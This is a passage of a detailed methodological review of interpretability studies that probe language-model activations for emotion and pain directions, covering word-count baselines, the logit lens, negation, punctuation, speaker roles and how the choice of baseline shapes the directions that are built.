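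To check that VADER works, Keeman also ran it on 90 texts from a public dataset, 80 with emotion words and 10 neutral. It separated them from the neutral AIPsy-Affect texts with an AUROC of 0.63. VADER therefore separated the emotional texts without emotion words from the neutral ones better than it separated the texts with emotion words. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets cover different topics. VADER's scale also runs from negative to positive, so joyful and angry texts partly cancel out in both sets. Still, removing emotion words did not remove the signal that a word list can use.

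Keeman replies that none of the words VADER rates as strongly positive or negative in these texts names an emotion. The most frequent are "hand", "block", "clean" and "like", with "death" and "died" further down the list. Keeman adds that the scores do not follow the target emotion, and for six of the eight emotions they have the wrong sign. Scenes of amazement have a median score of −0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1, and scenes of admiration −0.19, while the scores for rage, grief and loathing are slightly positive. Counts from a second word list, which sorts words by emotion, show slightly fewer emotion words in the emotional scenes than in the neutral ones and barely distinguish the eight emotions.

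This is a good answer to the objection that emotion words slipped through, but not to the broader objection that other words are enough to separate emotional from neutral scenes. A classifier can do that without identifying the emotion, or even whether it is pleasant, if some words are more common in one group. The share of negative words was about three times as high in the emotional scenes (0.031 against 0.011). Keeman's claim to have falsified the keyword explanation therefore holds if "keyword" means the name of an emotion, but not yet if it means any word that helps distinguish the two groups.

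### The missing comparison

A classifier trained on the same texts as the probe, but using only words as input, would test the broader explanation. The two word lists cannot replace this classifier because their scores are fixed in advance. VADER, for example, cannot learn that "withdrawal" tends to appear in scenes of betrayal.

Keeman's own results show how much training matters. The Reddit classifier picked the right emotion for only 5.2 percent of the emotional scenes, below the 14.3 percent expected from guessing among its seven labels. Yet Keeman's probes, trained on scenes of this kind, distinguished eight emotions almost perfectly. The scenes evidently contain information that a ready-made tool misses, so the failure of a ready-made word list is weak evidence about what the words contain.

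The usual word-only classifier represents each text by its word counts, with more weight on rare words. In the simplest version of this scheme, known as TF-IDF, the weight of a word in a text is

weight = count in the text × log(N / number of texts containing the word)

where N is the total number of texts. With 192 texts, a word that appears in every one gets a weight of zero, and a word that appears in only two gets 4.6 per occurrence. The classifier then learns one coefficient for each word and faces the same held-out texts as the probe.

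Both members of a matched pair should go into the same part of the data, training or test. If a scene is in the test part and its neutral counterpart is in the training part, the classifier will have learned that "brother", "daughter" and "college" point to a neutral text. It will then tend to get the emotional version wrong, which will make words look less informative than they are. Small collections also handicap a word counter, since a word that occurs in only one scene cannot help with any other. Word vectors ease this problem by giving similar words similar numbers, so what a classifier learns about "withdrawal" carries over to "debit".

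The March study comes closest to such a baseline in its test with vivid neutral texts. Keeman describes the first-layer probe as effectively a word counter. The vivid texts scored an average of 0.32 at that layer, falling to 0.04 by layer 10, which suggests that the model's processing corrects some mistakes that words alone would cause. It would be more useful to know how well the first-layer probe separates held-out emotional scenes from neutral ones. The early ceiling in Keeman's results could mean that models work out emotional significance quickly, or that the task needs little beyond the words themselves.

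Studies that did train a word-only classifier found that words explain much of a probe's success but not all of it. In the ten-emotion test by Bollepally and colleagues, a classifier using word counts was about five-sixths as successful as the best probe, relative to chance. A probe on the model's initial word embeddings, which don't yet include context, did about as well as the word-count classifier. The best probe's lead of nine percentage points therefore comes from how the model's later layers process the words.

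The size of that gain depends on which emotions the probe has to separate:

| Pair of emotions | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid and terrified | 61.4% | 60.3% |
| Angry and furious | 57.2% | 60.9% |
| Devastated and sad | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| Furious and grateful | 87.5% | 98.0% |

The activations offered no advantage in separating "afraid" from "terrified". Both methods did only somewhat better than chance, so the labels may be too close in meaning for anyone to separate reliably. The activations helped most in separating anger from gratitude, which a measure of pleasantness alone would also separate. A probe can therefore detect more than emotional words and still miss fine distinctions between emotions.

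Words alone also predict sentiment less accurately than activations do. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 for a classifier using single words and word pairs, and 0.97 for a method using activations. The paper attributes the gap to negation, sarcasm and phrases like "not bad". For toxic language and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, word patterns alone reached 0.90 to 0.98, so a high probe score on those tasks would be much weaker evidence that the probe detects more than words.

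Activation probes can have a larger advantage over word counts when the wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested this outside emotion, with probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right 94 percent of the time, and predictions from word counts were right 83 percent of the time. On 220 requests with deceptive surface cues, accuracy fell to 60 percent for the probe and 39 percent for word counts. The probe's lead grew from 11 to 21 points, but it lost about a third of its accuracy, so it had been relying partly on the same cues.

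An emotion study could use the same design. Keeman's scenes already convey emotion without naming it. The study would also need unemotional text that contains emotional words, such as a vet's routine notes on a racehorse called Fury. A probe that responds to both angry situations and words for anger could pass the first test and fail the second.

### What averaged word vectors can and cannot reproduce

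Tagliabue and colleagues ran a version of the missing comparison on their pain direction. Using four sets of fixed word vectors, they represented each sentence by the average of its words' vectors, then built a pain direction with the same method they used for the language models. On held-out sentences, these directions separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. The language models scored 0.91 to 1.00, so most of the separation requires no processing of context.

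The team argues that if word statistics explain the pain direction, they should reproduce its other properties as well as separation. The study has two versions of its sentences, one built from rigid templates in which only a word or two changes between categories, and one with natural phrasing. The researchers also scored 420 short conversations in 21 categories.

| Property | 25 language models | Four sets of word vectors |
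|---|---|---|
| AUROC, natural sentences | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| AUROC, template sentences | 0.82 to 0.94 | 0.72 to 0.79 |
| Cosine similarity of the two pain directions | 0.61 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Rank of gaslighting among 21 categories | 1st | 4th to 10th |
| Rank of the user's physical pain | 21st | 16th to 21st |

The two versions of the sentences lead to similar directions in the language models but not in the word vectors, presumably because the two versions use different words. The word vectors are also inconsistent about which category of conversation is the most painful, with philosophical musings coming first in two of the four. They also don't reproduce the large gap between harm to the model and harm to the user.

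Averaged word vectors do reproduce one of the study's more surprising results, the very low score for users in physical pain, which came last or next to last in three of the four sets. Tagliabue and colleagues argue that the cause differs, because the language models give lower scores when someone else is in pain and the word vectors mostly do not. That may be right, but the low score would be stronger evidence about how models represent pain if averaged word vectors did not show it too.

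The comparison shows that the direction is more than an average of word meanings, but it doesn't show whether what the models add concerns pain. An average ignores word order and gives every word equal weight, so a language model could differ from it just by tracking who does what to whom. The researchers also read the language models' activations after the words "I feel:", when the model is about to name a feeling, and the word vectors have no equivalent of this.

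### Reading a direction through the output vocabulary

Another way to check a direction is to see which words it makes the model more likely to produce. To choose its next token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, a token's score is the product u · h of its output vector u and the model's final activation h. Adding a direction v to h therefore changes the score by u · v, and sorting the vocabulary by u · v gives the words that v promotes and suppresses. Researchers call this technique the logit lens.

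The pain direction that Tagliabue and colleagues built from natural sentences most strongly promotes "hurt", "shame", "worthless" and "pain", along with the Dutch, French and German words for pain. It promotes "calm" and "relaxed" least, together with "fear" and "concern". This ranking makes it unlikely that the direction represents sentence length or some other accident of the dataset. But it can't show that the direction represents more than words, since a direction that represented only the vocabulary of pain would promote the same list. The translations add little evidence, because a multilingual model is likely to give words with the same meaning similar output vectors.

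The logit lens is better at exposing directions that have the wrong label. It has been especially useful for sparse autoencoders, also called dictionaries. These are separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from many directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it most, which can cause the same confusion that arises with probes.

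Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, report that three features they had earlier treated as emotion features in Llama 3.1 8B instead represent places and circumstances in which people tend to be bored, excited or lost. They wrote five scenes for each of twelve emotions and looked for the features that responded most distinctively to each emotion. The top feature for boredom promoted "wait", "waiting" and "patience", the one for excitement promoted "festival", "concert" and "camping", and the one for confusion promoted "street", "city" and "sidewalk". With only five scenes per emotion, this method can easily pick out a setting the scenes share instead of the emotion.

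The risk is even greater with fewer texts. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) selected 310 "emotional" features from a dictionary of 16,384 by comparing eight emotional texts with eight neutral ones about subjects such as cooking, scheduling and weather. With only one text per emotion, a feature for funerals would pass this test as well as a feature for grief.

Labels supplied by someone else are no more reliable. Tagliabue and colleagues searched existing dictionaries for three models and kept 110 features that repeatedly distinguished pain sentences from controls, but none tracked pain consistently. Of seven features whose labels mentioned pain, only one responded at all, and only in one or two of 15 comparisons. Yet the models completed all 20 sentences about physical pain with the word "pain", so the information was available to them. It may be spread over several features, or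 lie along a direction that the dictionary does not isolate.

The words a feature promotes also don't always predict its effect. Presa and de Oliveira found a feature that promotes "comedy" and "comedian", but when they used it to steer a model, a panel of language models judged the text to express embarrassment in two of three trials. Another feature promotes vague words like "atmospheric" and "impact", but it produced awe in all three trials. The logit lens shows only what a direction would do if it went straight to the output, but a direction added halfway through the network passes through many more layers, which can change its effect.

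A probe could also succeed by detecting the emotion word that the model is about to write. Keeman reads activations where the model is about to name the emotion, and Tagliabue and colleagues read them after "I feel:". Activations at these points may already encode that word, even if the text contains no emotion words. The model would still have to infer the word from the situation, so the probe would not just be spotting emotion words in the text. But its success would show that the model represents the answer, not necessarily that it uses this representation while reading the story. Averaging activations over the story, as Anthropic's recipe does, avoids most of this problem because the model has not yet been asked to name anything.

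## Do probes register negation, punctuation and whose emotion it is?

Where in the text a researcher reads the activation also limits what a probe can detect. Chatbot models process text from left to right, so a token's activation reflects only that token and the ones before it. "I burned my hand and screamed" and "I burned my hand but felt nothing" have identical activations over their first four words, so no probe that reads them there can tell the painful burn from the painless one.

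### Reading the last token or averaging

Many researchers therefore read only the activation at the last token. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain this choice for truth probes. In "The earth is round", only the activation at "round" has received information from the whole statement. They also compared reading at the full stop with reading at the word before it and found little difference.

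The other common method, mean pooling, averages activations over all tokens. The average depends less on any single token, but it includes tokens from before the emotional event. If a scene turns sad at the 15th of 20 tokens, 14 of the 20 activations cannot reflect the sadness. Anthropic's recipe reduces this problem by starting the average at the 50th token.

Punctuation complicates both probing and steering, because models can store information about a phrase at the mark that ends it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) showed this using film reviews that Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. Ablating a sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy by 38 points, and ablating it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18. Ablating random directions at every token changed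 accuracy by less than 1 point.

By this measure, nearly half of the direction's contribution passed through the commas. The share is smaller on a finer measure, the gap between the model's scores for the answers "Positive" and "Negative". Ablating the direction at every token shrank that gap by 71 percent, while ablating it only at commas shrank it by 18 percent. The commas therefore accounted for about a quarter of the effect, which is still a lot for punctuation with no sentiment of its own.

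The same team used short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and had the model predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous" about a gala. The researchers replaced some activations with those from a story with the opposite preferences, while holding the model's attention patterns fixed. Replacing the phrases before the commas reduced the gap between the two answers by 38 percent, and replacing only the commas reduced it by 37 percent. Full stops had a larger relative effect when the question was further from the preferences. They had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases before them when the question followed soon after, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each preference.

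Newer tests suggest that models differ widely in how much they rely on punctuation. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer logic puzzles and set the activations of chosen tokens to zero. In 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, full stops and question marks were both sufficient (the model still answered well with only those tokens intact) and necessary (it did badly without them). The same was true in 1 of 24 layers of a DeepSeek model and in none of Gemma's. The puzzles involve reasoning rather than emotion, and setting activations to zero is a drastic intervention, so the experiment doesn't show where Gemma gathers emotional information. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, found that deleting commas, articles and other minor tokens lowered models' scores on a knowledge test and a long-text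 test, even when the deleted tokens were irrelevant to the task.

Researchers should therefore read activations at the same kind of token in every text and check whether the result holds at other positions. Averaging over tokens needs a further check, because a text with more sentences has more full stops in its average. In Keeman's pair about the college fund, the two extra full stops in the angry version can move its average only slightly. But if angry scenes usually have shorter sentences, the same shift recurs across many pairs and becomes part of the emotion direction.

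### Truth probes that failed on "not"

A useful emotion probe must also give different scores to "I am angry" and "I am not angry". Models can make such distinctions, but only after several layers. In the smallest GPT-2, Tigges and colleagues found that words like "doubt" and "fail" scored as negative in the first layers even after "don't" or "never", then became positive a few layers later. Along a difference-of-means direction, the score flipped between the first and tenth layers in 89 percent of 27 examples. The median flip was less than half as large as the one along a direction trained to change the model's answers.

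Sentiment runs from negative to positive, whereas an emotion such as anger has no single opposite. A film that is "not bad" is fairly good, but a person who is not angry may feel calm, sad or nothing in particular. Negating an emotion should therefore lower the probe's score for it to the neutral level instead of reversing it.

Probes for truth provide a warning. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks to recognise true statements from the activations of LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model. They kept the best of ten probes for each test, which favours high scores, and read three of the last nine layers. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun":

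| Topic | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, with other negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. A probe that ignored "not" would give each negated statement the same label as the original and be right less than 20 percent of the time. The actual scores were higher than that but lower than the scores on ordinary statements, so the probes picked up only part of the effect of negation.

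Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It uses pairs made of a statement and its negation. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the statement and p⁻ its output for the negation, the method minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two outputs add up to 1, and the second when one of them is 0. A probe can minimize both without detecting truth, by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. The outputs came close to this at the last layer, averaging 0.97 for ordinary statements and 0.04 for negated ones, and accuracy was 55 percent. Subtracting each group's average activation, the usual precaution, did not prevent this. An emotion study that makes its pairs by inserting "not" runs a similar risk.

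Later work disagrees about the cause. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative facts ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10, with an AUROC near 0, but generalised well in the middle layers. This suggests unfinished processing in the early layers, which can't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed near the top of the network. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that a probe's success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

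The training texts also matter. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), training probes on statements together with their opposites improved generalisation, presumably because other features then no longer correlate with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann's last column shows a smaller benefit, but their training data included negations from only one other topic.

### Injuries that do not hurt

Tagliabue and colleagues tested their pain direction with 100 "numb" sentences, which describe painful situations in which the person explicitly feels no pain, each in a first-person and a third-person version. Across the 25 models, pain sentences scored about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations above the average of the study's 200 core sentences, and numb sentences scored from about 0.4 below that average to 0.3 above it. In every model, the numb sentences scored below the pain sentences but above all the other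 controls.

The team concludes that injury is a minor confound, but it appears larger when the numb sentences are compared with the controls. Half of the core sentences describe pain and half are controls, so the controls must average about −0.7 to −0.9, the negative of the pain scores. With pain at +0.8 and controls at −0.8, the numb sentences would lie 25 to 70 percent of the way from the controls to pain.

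The comparison also mixes grammatical persons. The pain scores come from first-person sentences alone, while the numb scores average the first-person and third-person versions. Pain sentences drop from +0.84 in the first person to −0.07 in the third, so their average over both persons would be about +0.39. If numb sentences typically score near the middle of their range, the effect of saying that nothing hurts is about half as large as it appears. Comparing only first-person sentences would be a fairer test.

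Averaging over tokens instead of using only the last one moved the numb sentences closer to the other controls. The researchers infer that most of the remaining injury signal is near the end of the text, where the model has just processed the negation and may not have fully integrated it.

The location is plausible. Tokens before the negation cannot reflect it, so if they carried a strong injury signal, averaging should have raised the numb scores instead of lowering them. The proposed cause is less convincing. At the same final token, the models tended to continue with "nothing" rather than "pain", so the negation had taken effect by the time they produced an answer. The team also read the activations near the top of the network, after most of the processing. In the much smaller GPT-2, ten layers were usually enough to flip the sentiment of the negated word.

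A direction can also give numb sentences an intermediate score even if the model has processed the negation correctly. Suppose that activations have one entry for injury and one for felt pain. Pain sentences average (1, 1), and the controls average (0, 0) because none of the core controls describes an injury without pain. The difference of means is then (1, 1), which weights both entries equally. A numb sentence at (1, 0) scores halfway between pain and the controls, or about 0 on the published scale, which is within the observed range of −0.4 to +0.3.

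Another possible cause is that the activation already encodes the word the model is about to write. Although "nothing" was the usual continuation, "pain" was about 50 times as probable after numb sentences as after ordinary controls, so the activation may also encode "pain" as a less likely continuation. Numbness can also be unpleasant in itself. Someone who feels nothing after a bereavement may not be well, and a direction built partly from grief and loss may correctly score a sentence about that person higher than a neutral one.

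These explanations lead to different predictions. If the model has not fully integrated the negation by the end of the text, the numb score should fall when a neutral sentence follows the negation, or when the text opens with the fact that the person cannot feel pain. If the direction combines injury with pain, neither change should lower the score much, but building the direction from matched injuries with and without pain should. If the score reflects the word the model is about to produce, it should fall when the text ends at a point where the next word is unlikely to name a feeling.

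### The suffix "I feel:"

The team ended every sentence with "I feel:" and read the activation at the colon. They also tried "I feel" without the colon and no suffix. The average activations were similar, but "I feel:" gave the clearest separation at the last token, so they used it for the main analysis. Choosing the suffix this way, like the choice of layer, favours the version with the best score.

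Tagliabue and colleagues built the directions for pain, fear, negative emotion and sadness with the same suffix, "I feel:", yet the directions behave differently in later tests. They use this to answer the objection that the suffix itself creates the pain direction, since a shared suffix alone cannot explain the differences. The subtraction supports their answer because it cancels any constant effect of the suffix.

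But the suffix can still determine what kind of difference the direction captures. After "The knife slices into my finger", it shifts the focus from the event to how the speaker feels. Without the suffix, the last token's activation might contain more information about the knife or the injury. A shared suffix can affect every direction in this way without making them all the same.

Salvaggio (2026), in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, takes the objection further. Since the prompts put the sufferer in the first person, the direction may represent the position of whoever is about to speak. It would then respond to an insult aimed at that speaker but not to a user's broken arm, even if it had nothing to do with the model's own state.

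### Harm to the model and harm to the user

The team's main evidence on whose pain the direction tracks comes from 420 short conversations. In eleven categories, the model is the target of harm, such as gaslighting, insults and shutdown threats. In five, the user is suffering, and another five are neutral. The researchers read the activation just before the next speaker's reply and expressed it in standard deviations from the average of all 420. They later added 60 control conversations in which the user speaks kindly to the model.

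| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| The user's suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Neutral conversation | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |
| Praise, compassion or validation for the model | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.58 |

Harm to the model scored higher on pain than the user's suffering did in all 25 models, though Ferrara's layer-by-layer results, described earlier, make this finding less certain. The user's suffering scored higher on fear and negative emotion, so a general response to unpleasant text does not explain the result. Averaged word vectors did not reproduce the difference in pain scores.

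Still, the two groups differ in more than the victim. The model faces hostility and pressure, while the user faces grief, abuse and illness. The harm is also written in the second person ("you") and the suffering in the first ("I"). Kind conversations scored lower than harm in 24 of 25 models, so being addressed as "you" does not explain the whole gap. But it may explain a good part of it. Kind words to the model score 0.57 above the user's suffering, which is more than half of the 1.03 gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering.

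The researchers also rewrote 60 harm scenarios so that the user aimed the same words at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", for example.

| Category | Aimed at the model | Aimed at the user by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and insults | +0.58 | +0.12 |
| Denying that the target is a person | +0.70 | +0.19 |
| Rude criticism | +0.25 | −0.15 |

The scores fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the category, while fear and negative emotion fell much less. This is the team's best control because it keeps most of the wording. In 19 pairs the rewriting changed a little more than the target, but the other 41 gave a similar drop (0.39 instead of 0.45). So the scores depend on the target of the insults, but also on their subject, because the self-insults kept nearly half of the original rise above neutral conversation. The split between the two is uncertain, since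 a user who berates themselves may also seem to be suffering, which lowers the score for another reason.

The very low score for suffering users remains puzzling. Among single sentences, the direction still separated other people's pain from the controls, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. But in conversations, the user's suffering scored below neutral talk, with physical pain lowest at −1.43. If the direction only responded less to other people's pain, the score should drop towards the neutral level but not below it.

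The tone of the reply the model is about to give could explain this. As the logit lens showed, "calm" and "concern" lie at the low end of the pain direction, which Salvaggio attributes to the controls the researchers subtracted. A good reply to a user with a broken arm is likely to be calm and concerned, while a reply to gaslighting may be apologetic or defensive. The score just before the reply might then reflect the reply's tone instead of anyone's pain. Comparing scores before sympathetic and unsympathetic replies to the same message would test this.

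### Who is about to speak?

Just before the reply in an ordinary chat, the network is about to produce the words of the assistant, the character that the model plays. The assistant is also the person the user has just addressed and the next speaker. A high pain score after an insult could reflect the pain of any of these, and ordinary chats cannot separate them, however many are tested. The score is equally consistent with a representation of the model's own pain and a representation of the next speaker's pain.

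Tagliabue and colleagues tried to distinguish between these candidates by swapping the roles. They first reworded many of the harms so that they could apply to anyone, then had the assistant say every line and read the activation where the user was about to answer. Harm to the user now scored +0.46 and the assistant's suffering −0.52, close to the original pattern. A direction that represented only the assistant's pain should not produce this result. But the network would still generate the user's reply if asked to, so the swap does not rule out that the direction represents a state of the network itself.

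Assigning a character made little difference. The researchers labelled the participants "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" and gave the second one of nine identities, including Marie Curie, a talking teapot and a masochist. Harm to that speaker scored between +0.57 and +0.60 with all nine. This fits a direction that tracks the speaker's position in the conversation, whoever the speaker is. But each identity came from a single line of dialogue, and the models may not have adopted it. Among replies that revealed an identity, chat-trained models stayed in character as the teapot 70 percent of the time and as the masochist 57 percent of the time.

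One small result, however, is consistent with a representation of the model itself. Harms that only an AI could suffer, such as shutdown, scored about 0.09 lower when the model played a human, animal or object character than when it had its own name, but did not score lower when it played either of the two AI characters. The drop appeared in only 16 of 25 models and is much smaller than the gap of about 1.0 between harm and the other speaker's suffering.

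The team also presented each scenario as a line one character says to another in a book the user is writing, so that the model is neither the target nor a character in the scene. The gap between harm and suffering, measured on the raw projections, shrank to 22% of its usual size. This seems to support the idea that the direction follows the next speaker, but the fictional frame may simply weaken any contrast between the two groups. The same framing shrank the gap along a random direction to 14% of its usual size, although that figure is less stable because the original gap was small.

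Asking models has not settled whose emotion a direction represents either. Ferrara added the pain direction while models answered questions about their own state, and compared the answers with the same models' judgements of a neutral passage by someone else. The models attributed pain to themselves at most 2.2 percentage points more often than to the passage's writer. For sadness and fear, the difference was 2 to 30 points in 6 of 20 comparisons. The small difference for pain could mean that the direction does not mark pain as the model's own, or that the models cannot report such a mark.

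A conversation with three participants could separate some of the remaining candidates. Suppose the user insults the assistant and a third person speaks next. Just before that person's turn, a direction that tracks the next speaker's pain should stay low, while one that tracks harm to the assistant should rise. If the user instead insults the third person and the assistant speaks next, the score should rise only if the direction tracks harm to the addressee, because the assistant, who is also the next speaker, has not been harmed.

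## What else differs between the contrasted prompts?

Two sets of texts can differ in many ways besides negation, punctuation and grammatical person. Angry texts may be longer than calm texts, as in the earlier worked example, and they may also cover different topics, use different sentence patterns or describe more extreme events. A difference of means includes all of these differences along with the emotion.

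Suppose that every property of a text adds its own fixed direction dⱼ to the activation, in some amount aⱼ. Subtracting the average neutral activation from the average emotional one then gives

v = Σⱼ (mean aⱼ in emotional texts − mean aⱼ in neutral texts) dⱼ

A property cancels only if its average is the same in both sets. Collecting more texts of the same kind averages out accidental differences but not systematic ones.

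Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, created a topic difference on purpose. They sorted texts for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, into five topic groups. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, while another of the same size drew about 90 percent of its texts from a single group. Directions built from the skewed set had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, so topic made up nearly three-quarters of their squared length. The steering score, which runs from 0 to 2 and combines expression of the concept with fluency and relevance, fell from 0.57 with the natural mix to 0.31 with the skewed set. Deleting the topic direction restored it to 0.58, so topic explains essentially the whole loss.

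The confound can also be the model's own answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which models judged whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. On the contradiction items, the models succeeded when they answered "contradiction" and failed when they answered "entailment", so a direction from failures to successes mostly captures the difference between the two answer words. The paper suggests balancing the answers across the two groups, removing the direction's component along the answer words' output vectors, or swapping the labels in the prompts. An emotion study would have the same problem if it sorted texts by the emotion the model had named.

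### Crossing emotions with topics

The usual protection against a topic confound is to pair every emotion with every topic equally often. The average activation for emotion e and topic t can be written as

μ(e, t) = base + E(e) + T(t) + I(e, t)

where E is what the emotion contributes on every topic, T is what the topic contributes whatever the emotion, and I is anything peculiar to the combination. Grief over an inheritance usually involves a funeral, for example, while joy over an inheritance may not. Averaging over topics and subtracting the grand mean cancels T exactly. It leaves the emotion's own contribution plus an average of the peculiarities. If these are unrelated from one topic to the next, their average shrinks with the square root of the number of topics, to 58 percent of its original size with three topics, 41 percent with six and 10 percent with the 100 topics in Anthropic's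 recipe.

Crossing emotions with topics doesn't remove differences in how a writer handles one emotion across every topic. If stories about terror always have short sentences and a fast plot, E includes that style as well as the terror. Hollowell read 300 of the generated stories and judged that 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion and that none used its name. This confirms the labels but doesn't show that the stories are otherwise alike.

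Hollowell also checked whether topic explains the arrangement of the directions, using 723 documents from outside the story collection. For each pair of emotions, Hollowell measured how strongly the scores along the two directions correlated across tokens. These correlations matched the cosine similarities between the directions at r = 0.91. Subtracting each document's average, which removes the effect of its topic, lowered r only to 0.90, so topic contributes little to the match. However, much of the match follows from the geometry, because two directions that point almost the same way give almost the same scores on any text.

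Keeman doubled the number of topics in AIPsy-Affect to six because, with only three, a feature that responds to financial betrayal could be mistaken for one that responds to emotion. This mistake is possible because the matched neutral texts keep the family and the money but remove whatever was at stake. With three topics, a feature that responded to every emotional scene about money and to nothing else would respond to a third of the emotional scenes and none of the neutral ones, for an AUROC of 0.67. With six topics, its AUROC would fall to 0.58, so a feature must respond to something the topics have in common to score well.

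Adding three more topics helps less with telling the eight emotions apart. Every emotion is already paired with each of the first three topics, which balances the averages, so the extra topics mainly dilute the peculiarities of each emotion-topic combination.

Intensity is still a confound in this design, because all 192 emotional scenes are at peak intensity and their neutral counterparts have none. A direction built from this contrast may represent high stakes as much as emotion. To check this, Keeman supplies 48 scenes of moderate intensity, such as irritation that builds up over a working day instead of fury that ends a relationship. If a probe detects emotional content in general, its score should fall for these scenes, whereas the output of a probe for the type of emotion should stay about the same. The moderate scenes cover only three of the six topics, so a fair comparison has to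 leave out the peak scenes on the other three to keep topic from changing along with intensity.

### Two sets of pain sentences

Tagliabue and colleagues dealt with style by writing two sets of pain sentences and controls. The template set keeps the length and verbs the same across categories and changes only one or two key words, while the natural set is written freely. Each set should be free of confounds introduced by the other's way of writing. For example, sentences about grief may run longer in the natural set, but not in the template set.

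The two resulting directions have a cosine of 0.61, so the sets share something, since unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would have a cosine close to 0. If we assume that each direction is the sum of a common part and an artifact of its own sentence set, and that the two artifacts are equally long and unrelated, then the cosine equals the common part's share of the squared length, which is 61 percent. Averaging the two directions would raise that share to 76 percent, because the artifacts partly cancel.

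Some of the 39 percent may reflect a real difference in meaning. Under the logit lens, the template direction promotes words such as "burning" and "excruciating", while the natural direction promotes "shame" and "worthless". The common part could also contain a confound, because the same team designed both sets around the same ten categories.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used seven types of prompt to build steering directions for the same behaviours. The directions were distinct but had similar effects on average, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one prompt type tended to be easy with the others. Two directions with a cosine of 0.61 could therefore have similar effects, but the cosine can't confirm that they do.

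### How the baseline builds in a separation

The choice of comparison texts had a much larger effect on the pain direction than the choice between templates and natural sentences. Tagliabue and colleagues published cosine similarities for three ways of building the directions:

| Baseline | Pain and fear | Pain and negative emotion | Natural and template pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain against the pooled controls, the others against neutral text | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
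| All against the same pooled controls | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| All against the same neutral text | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The last two rows leave out two of the 25 models. In the first row, pain looks almost unrelated to fear and negative emotion. In the last row, pain is closer to negative emotion than fear is, as fear and negative emotion have a cosine of 0.66 on the same baseline.

The reason is simple algebra. Put the neutral average at zero, and let p, f, n, w and b be the average activations for pain, fear, negative emotion, bad events in the world and bodily sensation, measured from there. The controls are the last four plus the neutral sentences, so the pain direction is

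v = p − (f + n + w + b) / 5

The fear direction, built against neutral text, is just f. The overlap between the two is

v · f = p · f − (f · f + n · f + w · f + b · f) / 5

The term f · f is the squared length of the fear direction, which is always positive. Including fear among the controls therefore lowers the overlap, however similar pain and fear are. The other unpleasant controls lower it further because they resemble fear. The fear direction has a cosine of 0.68 with negative emotion and 0.59 with bad events.

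Suppose, as an extreme case, that fear were the only control, that p and f were equally long, and that their cosine were 0.98, so that the model hardly distinguished the two states. The direction p − f would then have a cosine of −0.1 with fear, and the two states would appear slightly opposed.

The same thing happens in a milder form with five controls. Suppose that activations had three entries, for unpleasantness, pain and fear, with these invented averages, chosen to resemble the published cosines:

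| Sentences | Unpleasantness | Pain | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Fear | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Negative emotion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad events in the world | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bodily sensation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Measured against neutral text, the pain direction is (6, 5, 0), and its cosine is 0.59 with fear and 0.77 with negative emotion. Subtracting the average of the five controls, (4.8, 0, 1), instead gives (1.2, 5, −1), and the cosines drop to 0.05 and 0.23. The pain sentences are as unpleasant as before, but the direction's unpleasantness component has shrunk by four-fifths, and a text now scores lower on the direction if it is frightening.

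This could partly explain why conversations with suffering users scored below neutral ones on the pain direction. In the example, a text with two units of unpleasantness and five of fear scores below neutral text. The suffering users' conversations did score high on fear and negative emotion. Rescoring them with the pain direction built against neutral text would show how much of the effect comes from the baseline.

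The baseline also affects how similar the directions from the natural and template sentences appear. Their cosine rises to 0.92 when the baseline is neutral text, partly because both directions then keep the unpleasantness that all the pain sentences share. It rises to 0.80 when both use the same pooled controls, because subtracting the same average from both gives them a common component.

### What "distinct from negative valence" can mean

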